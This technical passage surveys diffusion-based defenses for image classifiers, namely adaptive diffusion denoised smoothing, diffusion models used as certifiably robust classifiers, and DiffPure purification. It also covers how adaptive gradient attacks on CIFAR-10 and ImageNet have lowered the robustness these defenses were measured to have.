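*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* fixes the total noise level σ in advance and varies how the procedure uses it. Its certificate comes from differential privacy, a theory about publishing randomized results computed from sensitive data. A procedure is private if a small change to its input barely changes the probabilities of its outputs. A robust classifier needs the same property, with the image as the input and the label as the output.

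Gaussian differential privacy uses a number μ to bound how well the output distinguishes the original image from the changed one. Telling the two apart is at least as hard as telling a draw from N(0, 1) from a draw from N(μ, 1). Showing one copy of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives μ = ‖δ‖₂/σ, where δ is the change to the image. A label with probability p before the change has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − μ) afterward, and the ordinary certified radius follows from this bound.

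When a procedure uses several noisy copies of the image, the squares of their μ values add up, so four copies with noise 2.0 reveal as much as one copy with noise 1.0. The defender can therefore divide a total budget of 1/σ² among several steps. A privacy filter lets each step depend on the results of earlier ones, provided the total never exceeds the budget.

The method, ADDS, makes each noisy copy as follows:

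1. Start from pure noise at the diffusion model's last timestep.
2. Let the model estimate the clean image x̂₀ from the current noisy image.
3. While budget remains, replace the estimate with (1 − w)x̂₀ + wx, where x is the real image and w is a small weight.
4. Apply the usual reverse step, xₜ₋₁ = aₜxₜ + bₜ · estimate + sₜz. The fresh noise sₜz partly hides the contribution of x. The step costs (wbₜ/sₜ)² of the budget, calculated separately for each pixel because the model predicts a different sₜ for each.
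5. When the budget runs out, finish without looking at x again, either with further random steps or with one-shot denoising, and classify the result.

CERTIFY then counts the labels, and the certified radius has the usual form with the total σ. One-shot denoising is the special case in which a single noisy observation of the input uses the whole budget.

The published pseudocode starts the budget at 1/σ, but the proof requires 1/σ², so implementations should use 1/σ². The two values agree at σ = 1.0, but at σ = 2.0 the pseudocode's starting budget would be twice as large as it should be, and the certificates would be too large.

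The experiments used BEiT large, 20 timesteps and 250 ImageNet images, and did not include CIFAR-10. The table shows certified accuracy at radius 0, in percent.

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot denoising | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| DensePure, 5 votes | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| ADDS, one-shot finish | 61.2 | 44.8 | 31.2 |
| ADDS, 5 votes | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |

ADDS gains four to eight points over one-shot denoising at the two higher noise levels but nothing at σ = 1.0. It leads DensePure with five votes by about one point, or three images. ADDS probably helps by producing sharper detail at very high noise, but it may turn a blurry dog into a detailed cat. These results are at radius 0, so they don't show whether ADDS certifies more images at the large radii that would justify so much noise.

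### Which approach to use

If only one radius matters, a fixed σ is the best choice. Setting σ to half the target radius is a good starting point, since σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 gave the best 2022 ImageNet results at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. The defender should compare neighboring values on a few hundred images, fix σ, and then measure certified accuracy on different images.

If clean accuracy matters and the required radius is at most about 1.5, a cascade of σ = 0.25 and 0.5 is worth trying first. It needs no training, and even the three-level cascade took only about 1.5 times as long as a fixed σ on CIFAR-10. Adding σ = 1.0 gives some guarantee at radius 2.0 but considerably lowers certified accuracy at smaller radii. The ordinary classifier can label images on which the cascade abstains, but without a guarantee.

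Dual smoothing makes sense when a single system must cover both medium and large radii, the defender can fine-tune the classifier, and the training budget is large. On ImageNet, multi-scale smoothing or a fixed σ of 1.0 works better for a defender who mainly needs radius 2.0. ADDS is worth testing only at σ = 1.5 or more, alongside DensePure with the same number of votes.

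## Using the diffusion model itself as the classifier

Multi-scale smoothing, dual smoothing and ADDS all use a separate classifier after the denoiser. A diffusion model that accepts a label as input can replace that classifier, because it usually reconstructs a noisy image best when given the right label. The certificate then depends on a single network, but that network must process every noisy copy once for each possible label.

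### Classifying by reconstruction error

A class-conditional diffusion model receives a noisy image, its noise level and a label, and estimates the clean image. Several groups turned such models into classifiers in 2023, among them Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, and Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*. The procedure is short:

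1. Add noise to the image x at some level s.
2. Reconstruct the image under each label and measure the squared distance to x.
3. Repeat with other noise levels and fresh noise, and average the distances for each label.
4. Return the label with the smallest average.

Bayes' rule turns these averages into probabilities. If all labels are equally common, P(y|x) is p(x|y) divided by the sum of p(x|k) over all labels k, where p(x|y) is the density of x among images with label y. Nobody can compute this density exactly for a large diffusion model, but the training loss gives a lower bound on its logarithm. The classifier uses the bound in place of the density. Write h(u, s, y) for the clean image that the model estimates from a noisy image u with noise level s and label y. Then

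e(y) = average over s and z of w(s) · ‖h(x + sz, s, y) − x‖₂²,

P(y|x) = exp(−e(y)) / Σₖ exp(−e(k)).

The weights w(s) set how much each noise level counts. The substitution is exact if the bound falls short of the true value by the same amount for every label, which is only roughly true in practice.

Suppose the classifier compares the labels "cat" and "dog" for a photograph of a cat, using two draws of noise. With the first draw, the error is 10.0 for "cat" and 10.9 for "dog". With the second, it is 14.2 for "cat" and 14.9 for "dog". The averages are 12.1 and 12.9, so P(cat) = 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. The errors differ far more between draws than between labels. If the classifier had used only the second draw for "cat" and only the first for "dog", it would have compared 14.2 with 10.9 and answered "dog". Li and colleagues therefore use the same noise for every label.

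The probabilities depend on the scale of the errors. Some implementations average over the color values instead of summing, which divides both errors by 3,072 on CIFAR-10. The classifier still predicts "cat", but P(cat) drops to 50.007%.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, give a reason to expect robustness by deriving the ideal model for a finite set of images. Its reconstruction under label y is an average of the real images with that label, weighted toward the closest ones. The error is therefore small for labels whose images lie near x, and a small perturbation hardly changes those distances. Trained networks fall short of this ideal, so their classifier first adjusts the input to make it more probable under the model. It had 75.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against adaptive attacks that could change each color value by up to 8/255, but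 this result is empirical and has no certificate.

The weights given to different noise levels matter more than the theory suggests. In a second paper, *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, the same group (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compared several choices on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 44.5% with the theoretical weights, 85.8% with equal weights, and 94.9% with the weights used to train the diffusion model. The theoretical weights mostly emphasize very low noise, where the model can reconstruct the image almost equally well under any label. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern on ImageNet, where the equal weights used in training reached 77.5% and the theoretical ones 71.6%.

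### A certificate without smoothing

The errors e(y) are already averages over Gaussian noise. When x moves by a small δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves only slightly, so the averages change gradually even if the network's output jumps. Chen and colleagues turned this into a certificate. With D color values and model outputs clipped to the range 0 to 1, they bound the slope of each class probability by

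L = (1/(2√2)) · (√(2/π) + 2/√D) · average over s of w(s)/s.

If the top label has probability at least pA and every other label at most pB, the label cannot change while

‖δ‖₂ < (pA − pB)/(2L).

Here pA and pB are probabilities from the Bayes formula, not shares of votes. The certified radius is small, at most about 0.39 even when pA = 1 and pB = 0. The average certified radius with the original weights was 0.0002. Equal weights raised it to 0.009, and dropping every noise level up to 0.5 raised it to 0.156. The paper's main text gives only the last figure, which is for a modified classifier that may be less robust in reality because it uses only very noisy images.

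The certificate is weak because it assumes the probability falls at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. Randomized smoothing has a similar weak version, which at σ = 1 cannot certify a radius above 1.253. The usual formula σΦ⁻¹(pA) has no such limit, since a probability close to 1 can fall only slowly at first. Chen and colleagues did not find an equally sharp bound for the diffusion classifier and left it to future work.

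The value 0.39 is approximate. The proof uses √(2/π) to bound how fast an error can change, but the paper's appendix derives half that value for quantities between 0 and 1, so the radius comes out too small. A later step, which converts errors to probabilities, bounds a sum of absolute values by a Euclidean length, and this can make the radius too large by a factor of √2. Correcting both steps would put the ceiling at roughly 0.5. An implementation can avoid the second problem by comparing the errors e(y) directly, as Chen and colleagues did in their experiments.

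They also searched CIFAR-10 for the steepest slope and found none above 0.02, but a search cannot rule out a steeper point. The 0.02 figure depends on the scale of the errors, which changes the slope and the gap between the labels together.

### Two classifiers for noisy images

To use the stronger formula, the diffusion classifier has to label the noisy copies that randomized smoothing produces. The ordinary version does this poorly because it compares each reconstruction with a noisy image. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate how probable the noisy copy is under each label. Their two noised diffusion classifiers use only noise levels above σ.

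Let v = x + σz be the noisy copy. The exact posterior noised diffusion classifier (EPNDC) goes through pairs of neighboring noise levels, s and the next lower one, r:

1. Add more noise to v until its total level is s, and call the result u.
2. Compute the average image at level r that lies between v and u. This needs no network: m = ((s² − r²)v + (r² − σ²)u)/(s² − σ²).
3. For each label, compute the image at level r that the diffusion model expects: m_y = ((s² − r²)h(u, s, y) + r²u)/s².
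4. Multiply ‖m − m_y‖₂² by a weight and add it to the label's total.

After testing all the noise levels, the classifier chooses the label with the smallest total error, meaning the label under which the model best predicts the added noise.

The approximate version (APNDC) begins with a clean estimate:

1. Denoise v in a single call without a label, which gives x̂.
2. For each noise level s above σ, add more noise to v to get u.
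3. For each label, reconstruct the clean image from u, multiply ‖h(u, s, y) − x̂‖₂² by a weight, and add it to the label's total.

The predicted class is again the one with the smallest total. APNDC is thus close to the ordinary diffusion classifier, except that it uses x̂ in place of the unknown clean image and leaves out the lowest noise levels.

The equations are safer to implement than the printed pseudocode, which omits the minus sign in front of the sum in both algorithms. Copied literally, the pseudocode would return the label with the largest error. The paper is also inconsistent about u in APNDC. It says that the method adds noise to v, but its derivation draws the noisier copies around x̂.

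Either classifier can serve as the base classifier in CERTIFY, as long as the program draws the extra noise afresh for each copy.

EPNDC, the exact version, follows the theory more closely than APNDC but certifies less. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the weights. EPNDC's theoretical weights become very large for noise levels just above σ, and at σ = 0.25 they gave only 67.5% accuracy. Ignoring all levels up to 1.0 raised this to 82.8%, but nobody knows the best weights, and an attempt to learn them failed because the errors varied too much. APNDC's errors have the same form as the ordinary training loss, so the training weights are a natural choice.

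The other explanation is averaging. EPNDC scores one noisy copy, so any accidental pattern in the noise affects the score. APNDC's total is a bound on the average score of many noisy versions of x̂, so it works like an ensemble of EPNDC classifiers. This takes only one extra network call, to compute x̂.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues certified 512 test images with 10,000 noisy copies of each. They used EDM, a diffusion model with 55 million parameters, and no data beyond CIFAR-10. The table compares APNDC, run with 1,000 noise levels, with the denoising systems from earlier sections. The entries are certified accuracies in percent at the best σ for each radius.

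| System | Extra data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser and Wide-ResNet, unchanged | no | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Denoiser and Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | no | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Denoiser and ViT, fine-tuned | yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| DensePure with ViT | yes | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| APNDC | no | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |

With 512 images, the 70.7% at radius 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about four points. The five-point lead over the fine-tuned ViT at that radius is probably real, but the lead at radius 1.0 is too small to be meaningful. FT-CADIS, the more elaborate fine-tuning method, matches APNDC at radius 0.75 and is slightly ahead at 1.0, but it starts from a classifier pretrained on outside data.

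APNDC would probably do better at radius 0.75 with more noisy copies of each image. Its 54.5% certified accuracy there comes from the system with σ = 0.25, which can't certify a radius above 0.80 with 10,000 copies. Most of the earlier CIFAR-10 results used 100,000.

Some of the gain could come from the newer diffusion model. Chen and colleagues checked this by putting EDM in front of a Wide-ResNet as an ordinary denoiser, and reached a certified accuracy of 59.8% at radius 0.5. That is four points more than Carlini and colleagues reached with a Wide-ResNet, but 11 points less than APNDC. Most of the improvement over Carlini and colleagues' pipeline therefore comes from using the diffusion model as the classifier.

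A simpler approach is to denoise each copy and then run the ordinary diffusion classifier on it. The next table compares this approach with the two noised classifiers.

| Classifier | ε = 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise, then ordinary diffusion classifier | 87.5 | 68.8 | 41.2 | 25.6 |
| EPNDC, 100 noise levels | 89.1 | 77.4 | 35.7 | 24.4 |
| APNDC, 100 noise levels | 89.5 | 80.7 | 50.8 | 35.2 |
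| APNDC, 1,000 noise levels | 91.2 | 82.2 | 54.5 | 38.2 |

EPNDC beats the simple combination at radius 0.25 but loses to it at 0.75 and is no better at 1.0. APNDC beats both at every radius, by about ten points at 0.75 and 1.0. Much of the method's success therefore comes from the approximation.

### Results on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels

For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels, citing a lack of class-conditional diffusion models at 256 × 256. They again took 512 images but could run only 1,000 noisy copies of each. Since earlier methods had no results at this size, they reran those methods with 10,000 copies. The table shows certified accuracy in percent.

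| System | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise (consistency regularization) | 36.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| One-shot denoising, then a separate classifier | 37.5 | 30.7 | 24.6 |
| DensePure | 35.4 | 29.3 | 26.0 |
| APNDC | 46.3 | 38.3 | 35.2 |

At radius 0.5, APNDC is 7.6 points ahead of denoise-then-classify and 6.8 points ahead of the best noise-trained network. Its lead is wider at 0.75. At 1.0, APNDC certifies 32.8% and DensePure 18.6%.

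These comparisons favor APNDC because the denoising systems used small convolutional classifiers without extra data, and their images were blurry from being shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged back to 256 × 256. A stronger classifier would probably narrow the gap, as it did in the 2022 experiments. But the comparisons also handicap APNDC, which used a tenth as many noisy copies. At σ = 0.25, it needed 991 matching votes out of 1,000 to certify a radius of 0.5.

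A single APNDC system, with σ = 0.5, does fairly well across the range of radii. It has a standard accuracy of 43.5% and a certified accuracy of 35.2% at radius 0.75. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 must therefore be at least 35.2%, which is within about three points of the best result at that radius.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues certified on full-size images. Enlarging an image from 64 × 64 to 224 × 224 pixels makes each side 3.5 times as long, so a smooth perturbation of length 0.5 becomes one of length 1.75. The same radius is therefore a harder requirement on the small images, which also contain less detail for telling 1,000 classes apart.

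### Sharing noise and pruning labels

A naive diffusion classifier runs the network once for every combination of label and noise level. With 1,000 labels and 100 noise levels, it makes 100,000 calls for one noisy copy. Two techniques reduce this number, and Li and colleagues had already used a form of both in 2023.

Sharing the noise across labels, as in the cat and dog example, reduces the number of noise levels needed. Chen and colleagues found that with shared noise, as few as eight levels were enough to maintain the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certification needs more levels, and cutting them from 1,000 to 100 lowered APNDC's certified accuracy by 1.5 to 4 points.

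The noise can differ from one level to the next. Chen and colleagues also tried reusing a single noise pattern at every level, but this did not help because it does not stabilize the difference between two labels. More accurate numerical integration over the noise levels did not help either.

Pruning labels reduces the other factor. The version by Li and colleagues uses fixed stages. On a dataset of pet breeds, it tries each label 25 times, keeps the five with the lowest errors, and tries those another 225 times. Chen and colleagues adapt the number of survivors to the image with an algorithm they call Sift-and-Refine:

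1. Start with all the labels and a short list of noise levels for sifting.
2. At each of these levels, compute the error of every remaining label.
3. Drop the labels whose error exceeds the smallest one by more than a threshold.
4. Compare the survivors on a longer list of noise levels and return the one with the smallest total error.

Ambiguous images take longer to classify than easy ones because more labels remain after the first levels. If pruning removes the correct label, the vote for that noisy copy is wrong, which lowers pA but leaves the certificate valid.

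Removing candidate classes in fixed stages also saves many network calls. In one ImageNet test, Chen and colleagues cut the candidates from 1,000 to 500, 80 and 40 as the number of noise levels rose to 50. This took 5,700 network calls instead of 50,000 and gave 59.2% accuracy, the highest of the 16 schedules they tried.

The paper's introduction claims a thousandfold saving on ImageNet, but its pruning times support a factor of about 30, from 3 million seconds per certified image to 100,000, or more than a day, on one RTX 3090 GPU. The shared noise may account for the rest. The paper calls this faster than DensePure, which needs about 300,000 seconds, but DensePure's time covers ten times as many noisy copies. With the same number of copies, APNDC would take roughly three times as long.

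Changing the network can also remove the dependence on the number of labels. In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed a diffusion model whose last layer predicts the noise for all labels at once. This requires training a new model, so it loses the main convenience of the approach.

### One model or two

A diffusion classifier avoids the denoising shift because no second network classifies the denoised images. It was trained on every noise level, so noisy inputs resemble its training data. This is probably why APNDC does so well on CIFAR-10 with only the 50,000 training images.

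The approach is of little use to the owner of an approved classifier, since it replaces that classifier and the certificate applies only to the replacement. It also needs a diffusion model conditioned on the labels used in the classification task. An unconditional model, such as the one in the 2022 ImageNet experiments, can denoise images for any classifier but cannot classify them itself. Unlabeled data can therefore be enough to train a good denoiser, but not a diffusion classifier.

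The number of labels determines whether the amount of compute is manageable. Denoise-then-classify makes one diffusion call per noisy copy, however many labels there are. APNDC with 100 noise levels makes about 1,000 calls on CIFAR-10 and, without pruning, 100,000 on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the benefits mainly theoretical for now. For practical use, they recommend the original diffusion classifier over their own noised versions because it sees both clean and noisy images and they consider it more robust, although its proven radius is tiny. That recommendation rests on intuition and attack results, so it doesn't help someone who needs a certificate.

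A diffusion classifier makes the most sense when the data has few classes, a good class-conditional model is available, and no strong pretrained classifier exists. When there are many classes, a fast classifier could first pick a shortlist. Li and colleagues found that using a weak ordinary classifier this way made the diffusion classifier faster and more accurate. The smoothing theorem would still apply to the combination, but the defender would again need two models.

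### Full-size images and text-to-image models

The ordinary diffusion classifier works on full-size images. Li and colleagues used DiT, a transformer trained to generate ImageNet images from labels, and measured 77.5% accuracy at 256 × 256 pixels and 79.1% at 512 × 512. Both results are close to that of a ResNet-101 trained on the same data (77.7%) and below that of a good vision transformer (81.2%).

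DiT is hard to certify, however, because it works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. The formulas for noised diffusion classifiers require Gaussian noise of known strength in the space where the diffusion model works. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the pixels, and the noise is no longer Gaussian after compression. A defender could denoise the pixels and then classify the result with DiT, but the equivalent method on CIFAR-10 did much worse than APNDC.

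Text-to-image models have the same problem and need much more computation. They take a written description instead of a fixed label, so they can classify with any list of class names and no further training. Clark and Jaini did this with Stable Diffusion and Imagen. Li and colleagues measured 61.4% accuracy on ImageNet with Stable Diffusion, compared with 76.8% for OpenCLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Classifying one image took about 1,000 seconds even with pruning, so classifying 10,000 noisy copies would take about 116 days.

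The later paper *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses a text-to-image model only as a denoiser, in front of an ordinary classifier. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 5.2% to 57.0% at ε = 0.5 and from 1.0% to 47.8% at ε = 1.0. Adapting the models to the task accounted for 6.6 percentage points of the gain at ε = 1.0. The paper also claims higher certified accuracy than the method of Carlini and colleagues.

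*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* trains a small classifier on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model. This avoids the separate pass for each label that takes up most of a diffusion classifier's compute. The small classifier's robustness on ImageNet is empirical rather than certified, and lower than that of the best adversarially trained networks. In 2025, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* still paired an unconditional diffusion model with a separate BEiT classifier to certify predictions on full-size ImageNet images.

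## Diffusion purification without a certificate and how it is tested

A diffusion model can also protect a classifier without a certificate. Purification adds noise to an image, removes it with the diffusion model and classifies the result, aiming to eliminate the attacker's perturbation along with the noise. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, and reported that it withstood attacks better than adversarially trained networks. Stronger attacks have since lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy, the share of CIFAR-10 test images it labels correctly under attack, from about 71% to 46%.

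### One noisy copy and one label

DiffPure treats every image x as if an attacker had altered it:

1. Choose a timestep t* and noise the image to that point on the diffusion model's schedule.
2. Run the random multi-step reverse process from t* back to a clean image.
3. Classify that image with the unchanged classifier and return the label.

Most tests set t* to 100 of 1,000 timesteps on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet. The noise-matching equation converts these to σ of about 0.17 and 0.26, so DiffPure adds about as much noise as the lowest usual smoothing setting, or less. A larger t* hides more of the perturbation but also more of the image.

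Nie and colleagues justify the method with a theorem that the KL divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are) between clean and attacked images never increases as noise is added. The theorem doesn't give a figure for how close the two distributions are by t*. Changing all 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 1.74. At σ = 0.17, the noisy copies of the attacked image are centered about ten standard deviations from those of the original, so a network could in principle almost always tell them apart. Any protection has to come from how the particular diffusion model and classifier respond to the perturbation, which the theorem doesn't cover.

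### No vote and no bound

One run of DiffPure gives one sample from the random base classifier of multi-step denoised smoothing. CERTIFY would repeat the run 10,000 times and compute a certified radius from the vote count, but DiffPure returns the label from a single run.

The smoothing theorem still bounds how often a single run gives the right label. With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.99, each run is right at least 90% of the time after a perturbation of length 0.25. However, DiffPure does not estimate pA, and for most attacks that purification papers consider, the bound would be close to zero.

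Those papers mostly use the ℓ∞ threat model, which limits the largest change to any one color value, and add ℓ2 attacks as a second test. The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Covering every perturbation within the ImageNet budget on a 224 × 224 image would take an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, but the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 1.0 with 100,000 samples is 3.81. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue for this reason that certificates do not cover many threats that people cannot see, and they test only uncertified purifiers.

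Purification also takes much less compute than certification. A DiffPure prediction on CIFAR-10 takes 100 diffusion calls, compared with 10,100 for a certificate with one-shot denoising. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *ADBM* that a deterministic sampler gave 43.0% robust accuracy with one reverse step and 42.2% with five, so one call may be enough.

### Why a weak attack makes a purifier look strong

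The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves every color value a small step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, brings the image back within the budget, and repeats. The gradient must pass back through the classifier and every step of the reverse process. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, describe three obstacles:

- The reverse process chains many passes through a deep network, and over thousands of layers a gradient can vanish or explode.
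- Ordinary backpropagation stores every intermediate result, so memory grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 denoising steps into 40 GB.
- Each run uses new random numbers, so the gradient from one run is a noisy guide to the next.

An attack that fails for any of these reasons leaves accuracy high, as a robust defense would.

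Early tests relied on shortcuts such as BPDA, which runs the purifier normally but computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs constant memory. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a surrogate process, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps and so makes direct backpropagation possible. They used these gradients to attack the full defense. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 81.5% under BPDA, 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with surrogate gradients.

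The test of SODEF, a defense that does not use diffusion, is a useful control because the classifier's robust accuracy without the defense is known to be 53.7%. With adjoint gradients, SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.8%, but with direct gradients it scored 49.3%, worse than no defense.

### What a sound test requires

Checkpointing solves the memory problem and keeps the gradients exact. The attack stores only the intermediate images, then recomputes each step during the backward pass and discards that step's computation before moving to the next. Kang and colleagues attacked 1,000-step processes this way with nearly constant memory. The method is easy to get wrong, and Kassis and colleagues report faults in every earlier implementation they examined. In some, rounding made the backward pass use slightly different timesteps from the forward pass. Others ignored guidance, an extra term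 in some purifiers that pulls the output towards the input image. An attacker can exploit this term, so leaving it out of the gradient hides a weakness.

**Averaging over the randomness.** Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random runs before each step. Li and colleagues used 20 runs and found no further drop in accuracy with 40. Kassis and colleagues used up to 128 on CIFAR-10. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging over all runs can weaken the attack, because fooling different runs may require different changes to the image. Their attack concentrates on the runs that are easiest to fool and needs only 10 to 30 iterations. Kassis and colleagues disagree. They found that such special techniques, including the extra loss in DiffAttack, disrupt the search and do worse than a standard attack with correct gradients.

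Li and colleagues ran PGD for 200 iterations and checked that this was enough by confirming that 400 did not make the attack stronger. With 20 runs per iteration and 100 denoising steps per run, attacking one image takes 400,000 diffusion calls, each with a backward pass. That is about 40 times as many calls as certifying the image with one-shot denoising, which explains why most tests use only a few hundred images.

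AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, is the usual test for adversarially trained networks, but Lee and Kim found it weaker than PGD with EOT against purifiers. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack and 46.8% under PGD with EOT.

**Counting failures over repeated runs.** Most papers purify the final attacked image once and check the label. An attacker who can resubmit the image needs only one failure. DiffHammer therefore counts an image as robust only if all N purifications, typically ten, give the right label:

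worst-case robustness = 1 − (1/S) · Σⱼ maxᵢ Aᵢⱼ.

S is the number of test images, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if purification i of image j leads to a wrong label and 0 otherwise.

Robust accuracy can depend heavily on how repeated purification runs are scored. Suppose an attack leaves every image with an 80% chance of a correct label on each independent run. Scoring a single run per image gives 80% robust accuracy. Requiring all ten of ten runs to be correct gives 11%, and taking a majority vote over 11 runs gives 99%.

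Counting an image as correct only if it is labeled correctly in all ten runs lowers accuracy even without an attack. If every clean image had a 90% chance of a correct label on each run, only about 35% would be labeled correctly all ten times. Papers that use this count should therefore report clean accuracy by the same rule.

### How the measured robustness fell

All results below are for DiffPure, in percent. "WRN" means Wide-ResNet, and the two numbers after it give the network's depth and width. Except where the randomness is fixed, the result for each image comes from a single purification.

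| Data and budget | Test | Classifier | Images | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Nie and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 512 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.6 |
| | Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | 512 | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | 46.8 |
| | Kang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 128 | DiffAttack, checkpointing | 46.9 |
| | Nie and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 512 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 71.3 |
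| | Lee and Kim | WRN-70-16 | 512 | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | 51.1 |
| | Kang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 128 | DiffAttack, checkpointing | 45.3 |
| | Li and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 512 | PGD with EOT, checkpointing | 45.8 |
| | Liu and Wei (2025) | – | – | PGD, randomness fixed | 23.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Nie and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 512 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 78.6 |
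| | Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | 512 | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | 79.5 |
| | Kang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 128 | DiffAttack, checkpointing | 64.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Nie and colleagues | ResNet-50 | – | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 40.9 |
| | Lee and Kim | ResNet-50 | – | PGD with EOT, 20 iterations | 38.7 |
| | Kang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 128 | DiffAttack, checkpointing | 28.1 |
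| | Liu and Wei | – | – | BPDA, randomness fixed | 29.5 |

The figure of 128 images for DiffAttack is inferred from the robust accuracies that Kang and colleagues report for it, which are all multiples of 1/128. With that sample size, the 95% margin of error is nearly nine points either way, so the table doesn't show that DiffAttack is stronger than PGD. Kang and colleagues give the ImageNet timestep as 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, presumably a misprint for 0.15.

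On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attack, three groups using different gradients and attacks measured robust accuracies of 45% to 47%. This agreement, together with the checks by Li and colleagues, suggests that purifying each image once gives a robust accuracy of roughly 46%. The ImageNet figures are less settled because Lee and Kim could run only a tenth as many iterations as on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and colleagues certified 55.7% of CIFAR-10 images at ℓ2 radius 0.5 with an unmodified Wide-ResNet, while DiffPure kept 64.1% accuracy under DiffAttack with the same budget. DiffPure is also more accurate on clean images, at 91% against about 84% for the smoothed classifier. But a better attack could lower its 64.1%, unlike the certified 55.7%.

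Counting failures over repeated runs lowers the figures further. Kassis and colleagues report robustness below 17.19% when they combine that count with corrected gradients, but their introduction gives this figure without a dataset or budget, so it does not fit into the table. They also adapted an attack on image watermarks that makes smooth changes across many neighboring pixels, and report that it lowers the robustness of purification to nearly 0% on both datasets. They contrast this attack with norm-bounded ones, so this result isn't comparable with those above either.

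Some newer work still uses the weaker tests. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies purification to sound recordings and evaluates it with BPDA and EOT, citing the computing resources that full gradients require. On images, BPDA and EOT overstated DiffPure's robust accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

### What remains when the randomness is fixed

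Liu and Wei, in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, separate the protection due to random numbers from that due to the diffusion model itself. They use the same random numbers during the attack and the test, which turns the purifier into a fixed function. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD falls from 71.9% with fresh random numbers to 23.7% with fixed ones. On ImageNet, it falls from 63.7% to 29.5% under BPDA. Liu and Wei also cite a concurrent study that reported 16.8% with a similar test.

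They attribute most of the reported robustness to the difficulty of attacking a random system. The 48-point fall on CIFAR-10 exaggerates this effect because it is measured from the result of a weak attack. Measured from the 46% obtained in careful tests, randomness accounts for about 22 points. The ImageNet figure of 29.5% is probably too high, because BPDA does not use the purifier's true gradient and Kang and colleagues got down to 28.1% even with fresh random numbers.

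Whether 23.7% or 46% describes DiffPure better depends on the attacker. A purifier that draws its random numbers after the image arrives keeps them secret, so the lower figure assumes an attacker who knows more than most do. An attacker who cannot know the random numbers has no better target than the average run, which is what EOT optimizes for. Liu and Wei object that EOT then tests the attack on a single run, and they find that the EOT perturbation has a correlation of only 0.17 with the best perturbation for a given run. That low correlation is not a flaw in a test of an attacker who cannot know the run. The fixed test measures how much robustness would remain if the randomness stopped helping.

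Their explanation for the remaining 23.7% is compression. With fixed random numbers, a ball of perturbed images with radius 1.00 shrinks to radius 0.24 after purification. The compression rate is

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖₂ / ‖η‖₂,

where f is the purifier with its random numbers fixed and η is a small random perturbation. Defenders can estimate this rate by sampling, without gradients. It predicts robust accuracy well, as the CIFAR-10 results show:

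| Timestep t* | Compression rate, random sampler | Robust accuracy (%) | Compression rate, deterministic sampler | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.42 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6 | 0.36 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7 | 0.28 | 10.9 |
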